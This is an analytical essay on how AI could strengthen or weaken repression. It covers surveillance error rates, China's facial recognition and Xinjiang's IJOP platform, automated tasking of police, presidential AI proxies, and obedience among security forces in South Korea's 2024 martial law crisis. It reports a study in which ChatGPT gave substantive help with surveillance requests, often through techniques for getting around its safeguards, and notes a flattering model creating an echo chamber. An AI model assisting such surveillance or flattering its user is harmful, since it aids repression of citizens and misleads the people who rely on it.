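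At these error rates, wrongful arrests barely weaken the incentive to stay loyal. False positives make up most of the list, but they are only 1 per cent of the innocent population. As with the loyalty filter, deterrence depends on how much more likely a disloyal person is to be punished than a loyal one. If the police arrest everyone on the original list, those chances are 99 per cent and 1 per cent, so disloyalty raises a citizen's expected punishment by 98 per cent of the full penalty.

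If each of the 9,999 innocent people has ten close friends and relatives, the arrests could anger up to a tenth of the city. This is the backlash Anastasopoulos and Lian have in mind, and their main evidence is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. Health codes on people's phones determined who could travel or leave home, and local officials in Henan reportedly used them to stop bank depositors from protesting. After protests spread in November 2022, the government abruptly relaxed its controls on 7 December. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash".

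The case is weaker evidence than it looks. The codes were supposed to sort people by their risk of infection, not their politics, and much of the anger was about lockdowns, which confined people whatever their code. Economic strain also pushed the government to relax its restrictions, and the police kept detaining people who had taken part in the protests while it did so. A backlash against coercion can force a government to change course, but we can't infer from zero-Covid how many wrongful political arrests would be needed to cause that.

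### What fear does to the data

Repression can also make surveillance systems less accurate. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. A model learns to recognise criticism from examples of critical and uncritical writing. Where people fear punishment, many critics write nothing, and others hide their meaning in jokes and code words. The model then has fewer clear examples of criticism to learn from, and some of the examples labelled uncritical come from critics.

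Yang tested this with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. According to an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people reveal what they really think, and adding more data did not easily fix the problem. In an extreme case, protesters in November 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for a censor to find.

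Yang also found that data from freer countries helped the AI censor. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, he argues that changing the algorithms, computing power or amount of data cannot solve the problem, but his finding suggests that changing the source of the data can at least reduce it. Current language models learn from text written all over the world, including by exiles and foreign critics. They may therefore recognise an argument that few people inside the country dare to make openly, but they still can't detect an opinion that its holder has never expressed.

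AI censorship still has some use despite this problem. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes systems that automatically block sensitive material, often before it spreads, and shorten the time between a government directive and its enforcement. But it also describes self-censorship and coded language as a continuing weakness. Fear changes what people write but doesn't make their faces harder to recognise, which may be why the best evidence that surveillance AI works comes from facial recognition.

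### Surveillance and protest in China

China linked its police databases long before facial recognition was common. The Golden Shield Project, which its Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998, began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed the project at different times, so *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that did not. Where it was in place, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and spent less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods.

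In Xu's explanation, a ruler at first cannot tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. The ruler can spend money on everyone, so that the dissatisfied don't join the committed opponents in protest. Once surveillance makes it likely enough that the police will find the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than spending on everyone. Better targeting can therefore lead to more political arrests and to worse public services for people the police never visit.

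In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest since the early 2010s with police contracts for facial recognition. Prefectures where unrest was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically vary) bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the following quarter.

Whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder to establish, because police buy more facial recognition where unrest is already common. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how much weather favourable to unrest increased it in prefectures with more or less police AI. An extra standard deviation of facial recognition reduced the weather's effect by a quarter, and an extra standard deviation of facial recognition and cameras combined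 reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, nor did AI bought by other government departments.

This evidence is fairly persuasive, but the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so prefectures with more police AI may also have tightened control in ways that the data don't show. The result for facial recognition alone is statistically marginal in some versions of the analysis.

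A newer conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion with different data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protests within 200 metres, though some protests may have moved a few streets away.

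Both studies fit the view that identifying people matters more than filming them. Neither tracked the arrests, so they can't show whom the systems picked out or how many were innocent. Protest would fall if police found organisers in advance, but also if people stayed at home for fear of being identified afterwards. The studies are good evidence that facial recognition helps suppress protest, but they provide little evidence on whether software can find opponents who have never done anything.

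### Language models as surveillance assistants

A ruling group also needs people to build these systems. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) examined whether a public chatbot could do some of that work. Hussain gave the free web version of ChatGPT 110 requests, ranging from planning camera networks to writing software and profiling individuals, with the final set tested in May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 73 of them. It helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 that used known techniques for getting around a chatbot's safeguards.

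Hussain developed the requests by trial and error and did not claim that they were representative, so the figure of 73 does not show that ChatGPT helps with two-thirds of all surveillance requests. Some of the requests could have come from an ordinary security contractor. OpenAI's website didn't disclose which version of the model was answering. Someone who received substantive guidance would also still have work to do before they had a system that worked across a city.

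Even so, people have tried this outside a study. Hussain recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool was meant to identify human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities.

Language models could also reduce the work of sorting text. Hussain cites earlier research in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, classified text accurately enough for many practical uses after being given only a few examples. With such a model, a security service no longer has to pay staff to label thousands of posts before it can search for a new slogan.

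Such help would make a ruling group less dependent on programmers and analysts, but the same tools are available to everyone below it. A regional police chief could build his own watchlist without asking the national government for money or permission, and could leave his friends off it. Cheap surveillance software centralises control only if the ruling group also controls the data and decides whose watchlist the police use.

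### Central lists and local informants

When local police draw up the list of people to act against, they can protect someone by leaving him off it. If the central government compiles the list from its own databases, a local officer can no longer protect him by pretending she has never heard of him. She can still warn him, but she has to disobey a specific order to do it. A central list therefore shifts some power from local police to whoever controls the databases.

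A surveillance system takes much less power from local police and informants when its list is full of mistakes, because someone still has to work out which few of the 10,098 people are opponents, and they are well placed to do it. An officer can save the pharmacist by reporting that he is harmless, just as surely as by never naming him. Power therefore shifts to the centre most for people with a record, such as past protesters, and least for the unknown opponents whom the ruling group most needs help to find.

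Replacing informants with digital tools may also make surveillance more acceptable, because people no longer have to wonder which neighbours are informing on them. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but the digital kind did less damage to people's trust in one another and to the government's legitimacy.

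China has gone further than most countries with this technology, but it still uses a great many people. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in his book *The Sentinel State* that political control there owes less to facial recognition and GPS tracking than to the people a Leninist party-state can organise. Cheung (2024), introducing an interview with him, calls the infrastructure of domestic spying "labor-intensive". Pei still thinks surveillance is important. According to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), he considers prevention cheaper and more effective than crushing a protest once it has begun, when the army may refuse its orders.

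Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, reports that local governments recruit patrollers, "grid officers" who look after a block of households, and staff who monitor migrant workers or past protesters. These agents visit people, keep records and try to settle complaints. In many neighbourhoods, each agent starts the month with ten points and loses one for missing a duty such as a visit, or two to five for failing to stop a complaint from becoming collective action. More agents and more cameras were both associated with fewer protests, but only more agents made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest. Unlike a camera, an agent can promise an angry resident that someone will fix the problem, or warn him what will happen if he keeps complaining.

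There is some evidence that facial recognition reduces the need for police officers. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought it, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. But most of the people Guo describes are not formal government employees, so a fall in police hiring need not mean fewer people are doing surveillance. Officers may have moved from patrols to monitoring screens while neighbourhood agents kept visiting homes.

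Chinese cities now monitor their grid workers too. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises research by the sociologist Han Zhang, who collected 51,611 government procurement contracts. Grid workers must carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that introduced this monitoring. Zhang argues that the government has solved the problem of shirking. A phone can confirm that a grid worker visited a pharmacy, however, without recording what she told the pharmacist. The fall in protests is consistent with Zhang's argument but doesn't measure how honestly grid workers do their work.

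## How a central order becomes tasks for distant units

Phone tracking of grid workers and lists of opponents are useful only once someone has told the workers where to go and decided which officers will visit which opponents and what they will do there. Governments have traditionally kept large headquarters staffs to make these decisions.

### From an aim to an assignment

Suppose the five people who run an invented country want no protests before an election. Police stations can't act on that wish directly, so staff at headquarters first turn it into a plan that settles whom the police will arrest, whom they will only watch, and when. They then divide the plan into tasks, one for each person named, and send each task to a station. The station commander may adapt it, perhaps by asking to wait until after market day. Later the station confirms what its officers did. If someone on the list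 has gone to stay with his sister in another town, headquarters has to notice and give the task to the station there.

Much of this needs no AI. A database and a few rules are enough to send a task to the right station, remind the station, record the answer and pass the task on when an address changes. Language models could also automate the parts that involve reading and writing, such as drafting the plan or answering a commander who asks whether market day is a good enough reason to wait.

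The plan is the riskiest part to hand over to a model, because drafting it means answering questions that the five never considered. If they want their opponents arrested, for example, the plan has to settle whether that includes a priest who lends an opposition group his hall. A staff officer might ask them, but a model might decide without asking, and 200 stations could act on its decision before any of the five noticed that it had made one.

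### What the headquarters staff were deciding

Once the plan is under way, stations send questions back to headquarters, such as whether to hold a suspect overnight or let a funeral procession pass. Suppose 200 stations each send 50 questions a day. At six minutes each, the 10,000 questions take 1,000 hours to answer, which is a day's work for 125 full-time staff. If software answers all but 2 per cent of them, the remaining 200 take 20 hours, which is a day's work for two or three people.

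| Requests that reach a person | Minutes each | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (all) | 6 | 125 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 6 | 12.5 |
| 200 (2%) | 6 | 2.5 |
| 200 (2%) | 30 | 12.5 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because the requests that software can't settle will tend to be the difficult ones. Even in that row, nine-tenths of the staff are no longer needed.

The two or three remaining staff decide 200 requests a day. Whoever sets the filter decides the other 9,800 and chooses which 200 the staff see, so the staff are not directing the police in any useful sense. Suppose that 800 of the daily requests ask whether to hold someone overnight without charge. Changing the filter's standard answer from no to yes puts up to 800 more people in cells every night. Under the old arrangement, somebody would have had to explain the change to 125 people, any of whom might have misunderstood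 it, objected to it or told a journalist.

Checking the filter also takes staff. If it gets 1 per cent of its answers wrong, it sends out 98 wrong answers a day. Reviewing a random 2 per cent of its answers would roughly double the headquarters staff, to about five people, and would find only about two of those mistakes.

Cutting the 122 jobs matters because the people who held them used to know what the force was doing. The saving itself is negligible in a force of 100,000 officers. The person who replaces them may not be one of the five. An engineer or a ministry official who can edit the filter has more influence over daily policing than most ministers, and may be hard for the five to supervise.

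### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The best-documented system of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where the government has detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) analyses the app officials used to communicate with the platform. A security company took apart a copy from November 2017 to examine its code. ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, later published leaked government bulletins about the platform's use. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", but specialists the consortium consulted judged them authentic.

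The app sent officers "investigative missions". If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, for instance, an officer received the dates and the meter reading, with instructions to find out why. The officer chose an explanation from a menu, such as renovation, new appliances or farming, and stated whether the police should investigate further. The app recorded the officer's location when they submitted the form. For at least one type of mission, a senior user could pass responsibility to another official. The software therefore largely automated separating tasks, assigning them and collecting the answers.

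At checkpoints, the system could also specify an action, such as collecting information, holding the person for questioning or arresting them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after his release from detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, without anyone needing to call the officers there about him. The police explained that "they update the list every day" and advised him to stay at home.

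ICIJ quotes James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese classified documents, who called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgement. Human Rights Watch, however, found that much of the system seemed to consist of simple conditional rules, such as an instruction to investigate whenever a car's driver was not its registered owner. It could not examine the central system, which may have done more than the app revealed. But even simple rules give great power to whoever writes them. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, reports that administrators in Xinjiang often rated people on a 100-point scale and deducted points for having a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or just being Uyghur. The deduction for being Uyghur could affect nearly 11 million people.

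The app also scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks, and their supervisors used it to monitor them. How it calculated the scores is unknown. A poor record could be dangerous, particularly for officials from ethnic minorities, because the same campaign detained officials whom the authorities considered disloyal.

A leaked document shows how quickly officials detained people the platform had flagged. The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers four prefectures in the south of the region from 19 to 25 June 2017. That week the platform flagged 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", which meant the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could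 not detain for the time being. If these categories do not overlap, local officials cleared at most 419 people outright, or about 2 per cent. That share is approximate because some of the bulletin's figures for individual prefectures do not add up.

Party officials decided what counted as suspicious, and the software flagged people who met their criteria. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, including a woman whom the platform had flagged for four calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister. Local officials and police, not the software, evaluated the people on the list and decided to detain them, so a local official could decline to call someone suspicious. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest, but Human Rights Watch found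 no sign that either had taken part.

Some detainees did not come from the platform's lists. An official told Human Rights Watch that after his superiors imposed arrest quotas, he and his colleagues began to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. A quota gives local officers back some of the choice that a central list takes away, because they can decide whom to arrest to meet it.

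### Military targeting and immigration enforcement in the United States

The largest claimed staff saving comes from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse video. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) states in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that 20 people using Maven can now do what once took 2,000, a reduction of 99 per cent, which is slightly more than in the staffing example. He mentions the figure in passing and does not explain which tasks it covers or who counted the 2,000, so it is a weak basis for a general estimate.

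Rozenshtein offers Maven as an example of collecting data. His figure of 20 analysts handling as much material as 2,000 did does not cover the commanders who approve strikes or the crews who carry them out, so it doesn't show that fewer people choose targets or that fewer could decline to attack one. But it may mean that fewer people can question a target beforehand, and that each analyst has a hundredth of the time to spend on any one item. The Israeli analysts who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations had the authority to reject them but little time to assess them.

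Kang reports that AI systems already help track and detain migrants in the United States. Rozenshtein imagines a president going further and ordering the Department of Homeland Security to build a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action for each. In this scenario, officers carry out the system's millions of directives without question, and nobody sets enforcement priorities any longer because the system flags everyone.

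Rozenshtein moves too quickly from identifying people to arresting them. Suppose a system flags a million people, and each arrest takes two officers a full day. A force of 5,000 officers would need 400 working days. Someone would still have to decide whom to arrest first, although the system was supposed to make such priorities unnecessary. If the software ranks the arrests, whoever wrote the ranking rule makes that decision. Otherwise, field offices can choose the easy cases or quietly leave some people until last.

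Automation could go much further where the state acts by deciding on paper. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein suggests that a government could put every asylum application through a scoring model and adjust the model until it refused everyone. A refusal takes effect without an officer going anywhere. The president would determine the outcome by choosing the setting, and the caseworkers who might have granted a particular claim would have no part in it. Deporting the refused applicants would still take officers, vehicles and places to hold them.

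### A ruler's preferences in every office

Rules only work for cases that somebody has foreseen. For other cases, Rozenshtein proposes a "cognitive proxy", an AI system that applies a leader's preferences to decisions throughout the bureaucracy. He argues that even a president who loves detail can follow only perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, while nearly three million employees settle the rest. Those employees may misread the president's wishes, delay carrying them out or never hear of them.

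Developers would train the proxy on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to run their memos and decisions through it. In the conversation with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein calls it an "oracle" that they must consult before they adopt a policy. To stop it drifting from the president's views, White House staff would occasionally show him a sample of its decisions and feed his reactions back into the model.

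Suppose a station in the invented country asks whether to let a dissident's funeral procession pass, and the five have never discussed funerals. Without the proxy, the headquarters staff would guess what the five wanted, and might disagree with one another. The proxy would infer an answer from what the five have said about other gatherings, and could give every station the same one. Rozenshtein expects such a system to matter most in obscure parts of the bureaucracy like this one, because the people around a president already have a fair idea of what he wants.

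Goldsmith doubts that a leader's preferences are stable enough to train a proxy on. He cites the US military's strikes on boats near Venezuela in September 2025. A commander ordered a second strike on one boat, and President Trump later said he would not have wanted it. Rozenshtein, a specialist in presidential power, guesses that Trump would have approved as long as it caused him no trouble. Given this disagreement, it is hard to know which answer a proxy should have learned.

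Rozenshtein replies that the proxy only has to follow the president's wishes better than the employees who now make the decisions, and that it would help least in prominent cases like the boat strikes. This is a good answer for routine permits and benefits, but it is less reassuring for a ruling group engaged in repression. A local decision about a funeral can become a national crisis by evening, and one mistaken inference by the proxy would reach every station at once, whereas human subordinates who guess wrongly tend to make different mistakes from one another.

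Goldsmith also points out that officials learn things by arguing with one another, including facts the president did not know when he formed his opinion. A sensible president might therefore want some models trained on expert subordinates. Rozenshtein accepts this and thinks several such models would still strengthen presidential control. But they would also bring back delegation, since each expert would shape the answers in one field.

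The evidence that anyone has built a proxy is thin. Rozenshtein's lecture presents one case as real, in which DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, used Meta's AI model Llama 2 to classify federal employees' replies to a Trump administration email asking them to accept new conditions or resign. He was more cautious when talking to Goldsmith, saying that he knew of DOGE's work only from press reports and was unsure how far it had got. Sorting replies to an email is also a much simpler task than working out what a president would think about wetlands. When Goldsmith questioned whether the US government could build the full system within three to five years, Rozenshtein largely agreed. He argued instead that even small increases in the power of an already strong presidency would matter a great deal, which is a more modest claim and easier to believe.

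Whoever picks the sample of decisions for review can make the system look obedient, a weakness that neither of them discusses. In the staffing example, software settles 49,000 requests in a five-day week, so if the five review 50, they see about one in a thousand. The Tang emperors' eunuchs gained power by choosing which reports the emperor read first, and a small staff around a proxy would be in a similar position.

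In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), a reply to Rozenshtein in the online publication Lawfare, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli thinks that presidents stand to gain more from using AI to draw information up to them than from using it to push their preferences down. He envisages a single model in the Oval Office, connected to AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks). Each agent would cover one department or one function, such as legal analysis, and would work from its own classified and public data. Keeping the data separate would stop one agent's invented facts from spreading to the others. The president would consult the model much as John F. Kennedy consulted his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis.

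DiNapoli considers this inevitable because company executives already use AI to test their strategies and federal agencies are adopting it quickly, so a president who held back would fall behind his own subordinates. He cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44 per cent of senior executives said they would override a planned decision on the basis of AI insights. Executives' answers to a software company are weak evidence about presidents, but a president does seem likely to consult some such model. It is less certain that the model could track what distant units are doing. Departments would have to supply the data, and officials may distort data that their superiors judge them by, as Chinese cities showed.

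DiNapoli sees few legal restrictions on such a model, but he asks whether a president who deferred to it would be giving up a duty the US Constitution assigns to the president personally. He also worries that a model that tends to flatter its user would create an echo chamber at the top of government.

A ruling group could combine the two designs, using DiNapoli's to decide what it wants and Rozenshtein's to apply the decision everywhere. Together, the designs might replace most of the people between the rulers and the station commander, but they would not replace the commander or the officers he sends out.

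### Where central tasking breaks down

In Xinjiang, officers made only cursory checks when they had no time or wish to carry out a mission. One official told Human Rights Watch that when the platform had lost track of villagers, he would ask them whether they had been working in the fields for the past few days and had gone nowhere. When they said yes, he entered that in the app. He said there were too many missions to do seriously and "nobody is doing this work properly".

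He had not refused an order, and his record would have looked complete. If the score rewarded finished missions, he may even have scored well. The system also used his answers to decide whom to investigate next, so careless checking could mislead the centre for months. The official said that at first, when he and his colleagues labelled someone suspicious, the village committee and police would take them away, but that later he and his colleagues rarely used the label. The June 2017 bulletin, in which almost nobody was cleared, may therefore describe a time when officials were more diligent or more frightened.

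In the same bulletin, the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee criticised "mediocre handling" of the checks. The bulletin listed people who had moved away, phones registered under false names, and dead people whose documents someone was still using. It described civil servants and university students as "difficult to handle". In a handwritten note on the bulletin, Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, told the four prefectures to intensify their checks and report back.

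The committee responded by telling the prefectures to send more people to knock on doors, using police, village organisations, visiting work teams and groups of ten households responsible for watching one another. The platform could detect that a driver's name did not match the car owner's, but someone local had to find out why. A neighbour could quickly explain, for example, that a man was driving his brother's car because his own had broken down.

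From 2014 the authorities in Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies, in addition to the police, to visit and watch residents. According to Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang*, officials used the platform to assign millions of investigations. The Strategist, published by an Australian research institute, describes how the authorities interned Anayit Abliz at 18 for using a file-sharing app. While he was in detention, neighbourhood officials visited his family six times in one week.

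ICIJ describes another leaked bulletin that ordered local officials to screen almost two million users of the file-sharing app Zapya. If each check took half an hour, one person would need 125,000 working days. Split among 200,000 officials, the work would take each of them less than a day. The platform let a few people order screening on this scale, but only because the region already had enough officials to carry it out. A small ruling group without them would get the same list but be unable to work through it.

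Holding people takes labour and buildings as well. The official who described the arrest quotas recalled that the existing centres ran out of room, so the authorities built more. Even preventing one family from travelling can take a lot of labour and equipment. Kang describes the Yangs, farmers in eastern China who have tried about 20 times in recent years to go to Beijing and complain about the seizure of their land. The government receives their ticket bookings automatically, but somebody has to send the masked men who often seize them before they set off. More than a dozen cameras surround their house, and police lights shine on it.

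Human Rights Watch expected that the authorities might eventually collect more of the information automatically, which would spare officials many visits. Automation would help more with questions that a record can answer, such as where a car went, than with judging whether a man is likely to cause trouble. Officers would still have to make arrests.

Relying on one system also creates a danger that a large headquarters staff did not. Suppose the invented country has dismissed all but three of its 125 staff when the filter stops working. Each of the three can answer 80 requests in an eight-hour day, so together they answer 240 of the 10,000 and leave 9,760 unanswered. In the first few months after the dismissals, former staff could help if headquarters could find them and they still remembered the work. After a few years, there might be nobody left who had done it.

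A filter that keeps running but makes errors could be worse than one that stops. If a faulty update sent all 200 stations an order to release their detainees, or to arrest everyone on an old list, the three people at headquarters would see only the requests that the same faulty filter referred to them. They might first hear of the problem from a station commander who found the order odd and rang to check. A commander with years of experience is quite likely to do that, but he may not if he has spent those years carrying out whatever appears on the screen, with a score that falls when he is slow.

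## Whether soldiers, police and AI agents carry out the orders

A station commander who objects to an order can resist it openly or covertly. In the invented country, the commander who receives the order to arrest the pharmacist could refuse openly, which would force headquarters to punish him or back down. He could delay by asking for the order in writing and then querying the address. He could leak the order to the pharmacist or a journalist. He could also defect and put his officers at the opposition's disposal.

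Delay is the safest choice for someone who does not want to carry out an order, because headquarters will struggle to tell it from incompetence. Even people with no power to refuse, such as a clerk who types a list of names, can leak. Defection hurts the ruling group most, since it loses a unit and its opponents gain one. *Repressive agent defections* (2019), a formal model of leaders and their militaries, suggests that the fear of defection can lead to repression. A crackdown can make a leader's position look stronger than it is, and soldiers are less likely to desert a leader who looks likely to survive.

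Whether the commander carries out the order depends on his conscience, his chance of being caught, and what he thinks other commanders will do. He will probably go to prison if he refuses alone, but the next government may honor him if everyone refuses.

### Obedience as a coordination problem

Suppose the ruling group orders ten units to put down a large protest, and each obeys only if it expects at least six of the other nine to obey. If fewer do, the crackdown might fail and the units that took part might end up in court.

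If each of the ten units expects the other nine to obey, all ten obey, and if each expects the other nine to refuse, all ten refuse. In both cases the units' expectations turn out to be right, and no unit would do better by changing its decision alone. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the same ten commanders, with the same private opinion of the order, could all obey or all refuse.

Obedience can survive a few refusals. In a group of ten units, each might obey only if it sees at least six others obeying. If three units refuse on principle, each of the other seven still sees six others obeying, so it obeys too. If a fourth refuses, each of the remaining six sees only five, and they all stop. Restoring obedience is harder than breaking it, because once all ten are refusing, six must obey regardless of what the others do before the rest will join them.

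Commanders usually have to guess whether other units will obey. If a commander gives each of the other nine units an 80 per cent chance of obeying, and treats their decisions as independent, the chance that at least six will obey is 91 per cent. If he gives each a 50 per cent chance, that falls to 25 per cent. A rumour that makes every unit seem slightly less reliable can lower his estimate more than one unit's open refusal would.

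A signal that all commanders receive together can change every commander's guess about what the others will do. If headquarters writes privately to each of ten commanders that the other nine have agreed to obey, he may believe the letter and still wonder whether the others believed theirs. If all ten hear the same announcement in one room, each knows that the others heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. A public signal can work just as well against the ruling group, for instance when a unit changes sides on live television.

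In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, Dragu and Lupu model repression as a coordination game among security forces once opposition to the regime has grown powerful enough. In quiet times, police officers can arrest a dissident without considering what other officers will do. When the regime might fall, officers who expect others to disobey will disobey too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to order repression. Dragu and Lupu treat these expectations as a restraint on repression separate from punishment and moral norms. They find this restraint has the most potential in regimes between democracy and full autocracy, where they think legal rules might also be especially effective. A law that plainly forbids an order gives each officer a reason to expect others to refuse it.

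Their argument is theoretical, and the most detailed evidence on how armed units guess what others will do comes from coups. Singh's *Seizing power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that officers want to avoid joining the losing side or fighting their own colleagues, so plotters win by persuading the army that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review from the Australian Institute of International Affairs. It would explain why plotters head for the radio station so early, and why coups tend to involve little bloodshed. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh owes much of this to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge.

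In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes another tactic from the book. The plotters call the senior officers together, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Officers who never agreed see that nobody objects and conclude that the others support the coup.

The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz finds Singh's theory compelling but thinks it overstates the importance of controlling information. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, she points out that soldiers took over Turkey's state broadcaster in 2016 and their coup still failed. Singh explains such cases by saying that the message must be good as well as widely heard, and he blames a garbled message for the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela. This explanation is hard to test because almost any failed coup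 can be blamed on a bad message. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages and nearly succeeded before loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging there. She also suggests that a message may persuade only an army that already considers the government illegitimate.

Her objections imply limits on what better communications could do for a ruler. A system that told every unit, instantly and convincingly, that all the others were obeying might sway undecided units, but it would have less effect on those that had already decided. Winning over the generals is not enough either. The August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union failed even though all the high-level officers supported it.

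### South Korea, December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers could vote to lift it. A court later found that he had ordered Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Army Special Warfare Command, to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026), the judges concluded that he meant the lawmakers.

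Some of the first resistance came from people whose job was to approve or review requests. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) recounts that army helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. After the first request at 22:46, he refused three times because he was given no clear reason for the crossing, which delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. When the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered troops to seize the National Election Commission's servers, the command's legal director and all six of her colleagues objected. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, Ryu Ga-young, reported that its orders were illegal. The 1st Corps sent no troops, although other corps did.

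Several commanders obeyed the order to deploy but balked at later orders. Three days after the declaration, Kwak said on an opposition lawmaker's YouTube channel that he had sent his troops to the Assembly but defied the order to drag lawmakers out (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, asked his subordinates whether they could carry out Yoon's order. They replied, "It's hard enough to even enter, we can't do it", and he did not repeat the order. He said about 40 of his 200 troops entered the grounds and none reached the main building (The Korea Times, 2024).

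Others disobeyed without saying so. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent police to the Assembly. But according to Financial News (2025), he testified that he had already decided not to carry out the order to arrest lawmakers, so he didn't mention it when a minister telephoned him at 23:36. A lawmaker told The Korea Times (2024) that the Election Commission kept its servers because of soldiers' "passive resistance", and that one counterintelligence officer had turned back at a motorway rest stop.

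Meanwhile the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, asked citizens in a broadcast to come to the Assembly. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* treats this as an example of how quickly social media can gather people. Thousands blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers climb the walls, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025). At 01:02 the lawmakers voted to lift martial law. The troops left soon afterwards, and nobody had fired a shot at the crowd.

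The vote looks a lot like the shared signal in the ten-unit example, because every commander could learn of it at about the same time and expect the others to have learned of it too. Lee Jin-woo said he withdrew his troops before Yoon had announced the end of martial law. Before the vote, Yoon had tried to prevent this effect. The court found that he had told Lee to press ahead even if the vote passed, because he could declare martial law a second or third time.

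But the vote also changed the law, so some commanders may have left out of respect for it, regardless of what they expected other commanders to do. The earliest refusals fit the coordination model even less well. Colonel Kim turned the helicopters away nineteen minutes after the declaration, when he could have known very little about what other officers would do. He refused because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The few people who acted early on their own judgement gave lawmakers time to hold the vote, which everyone else could then treat as a signal.

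The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* notes that the paratroopers had grown up with films and novels about the country's past military rule. This may have helped the troops guess what the others were thinking, because a soldier who had seen those films would know that the rest of his unit had seen them too.

South Korean courts and prosecutors now judge some of these officers more harshly. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for their parts in the insurrection, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Lee received 15 years and Kwak nine. The court punished Kwak for his part in the operation despite his claim that he defied the later order.

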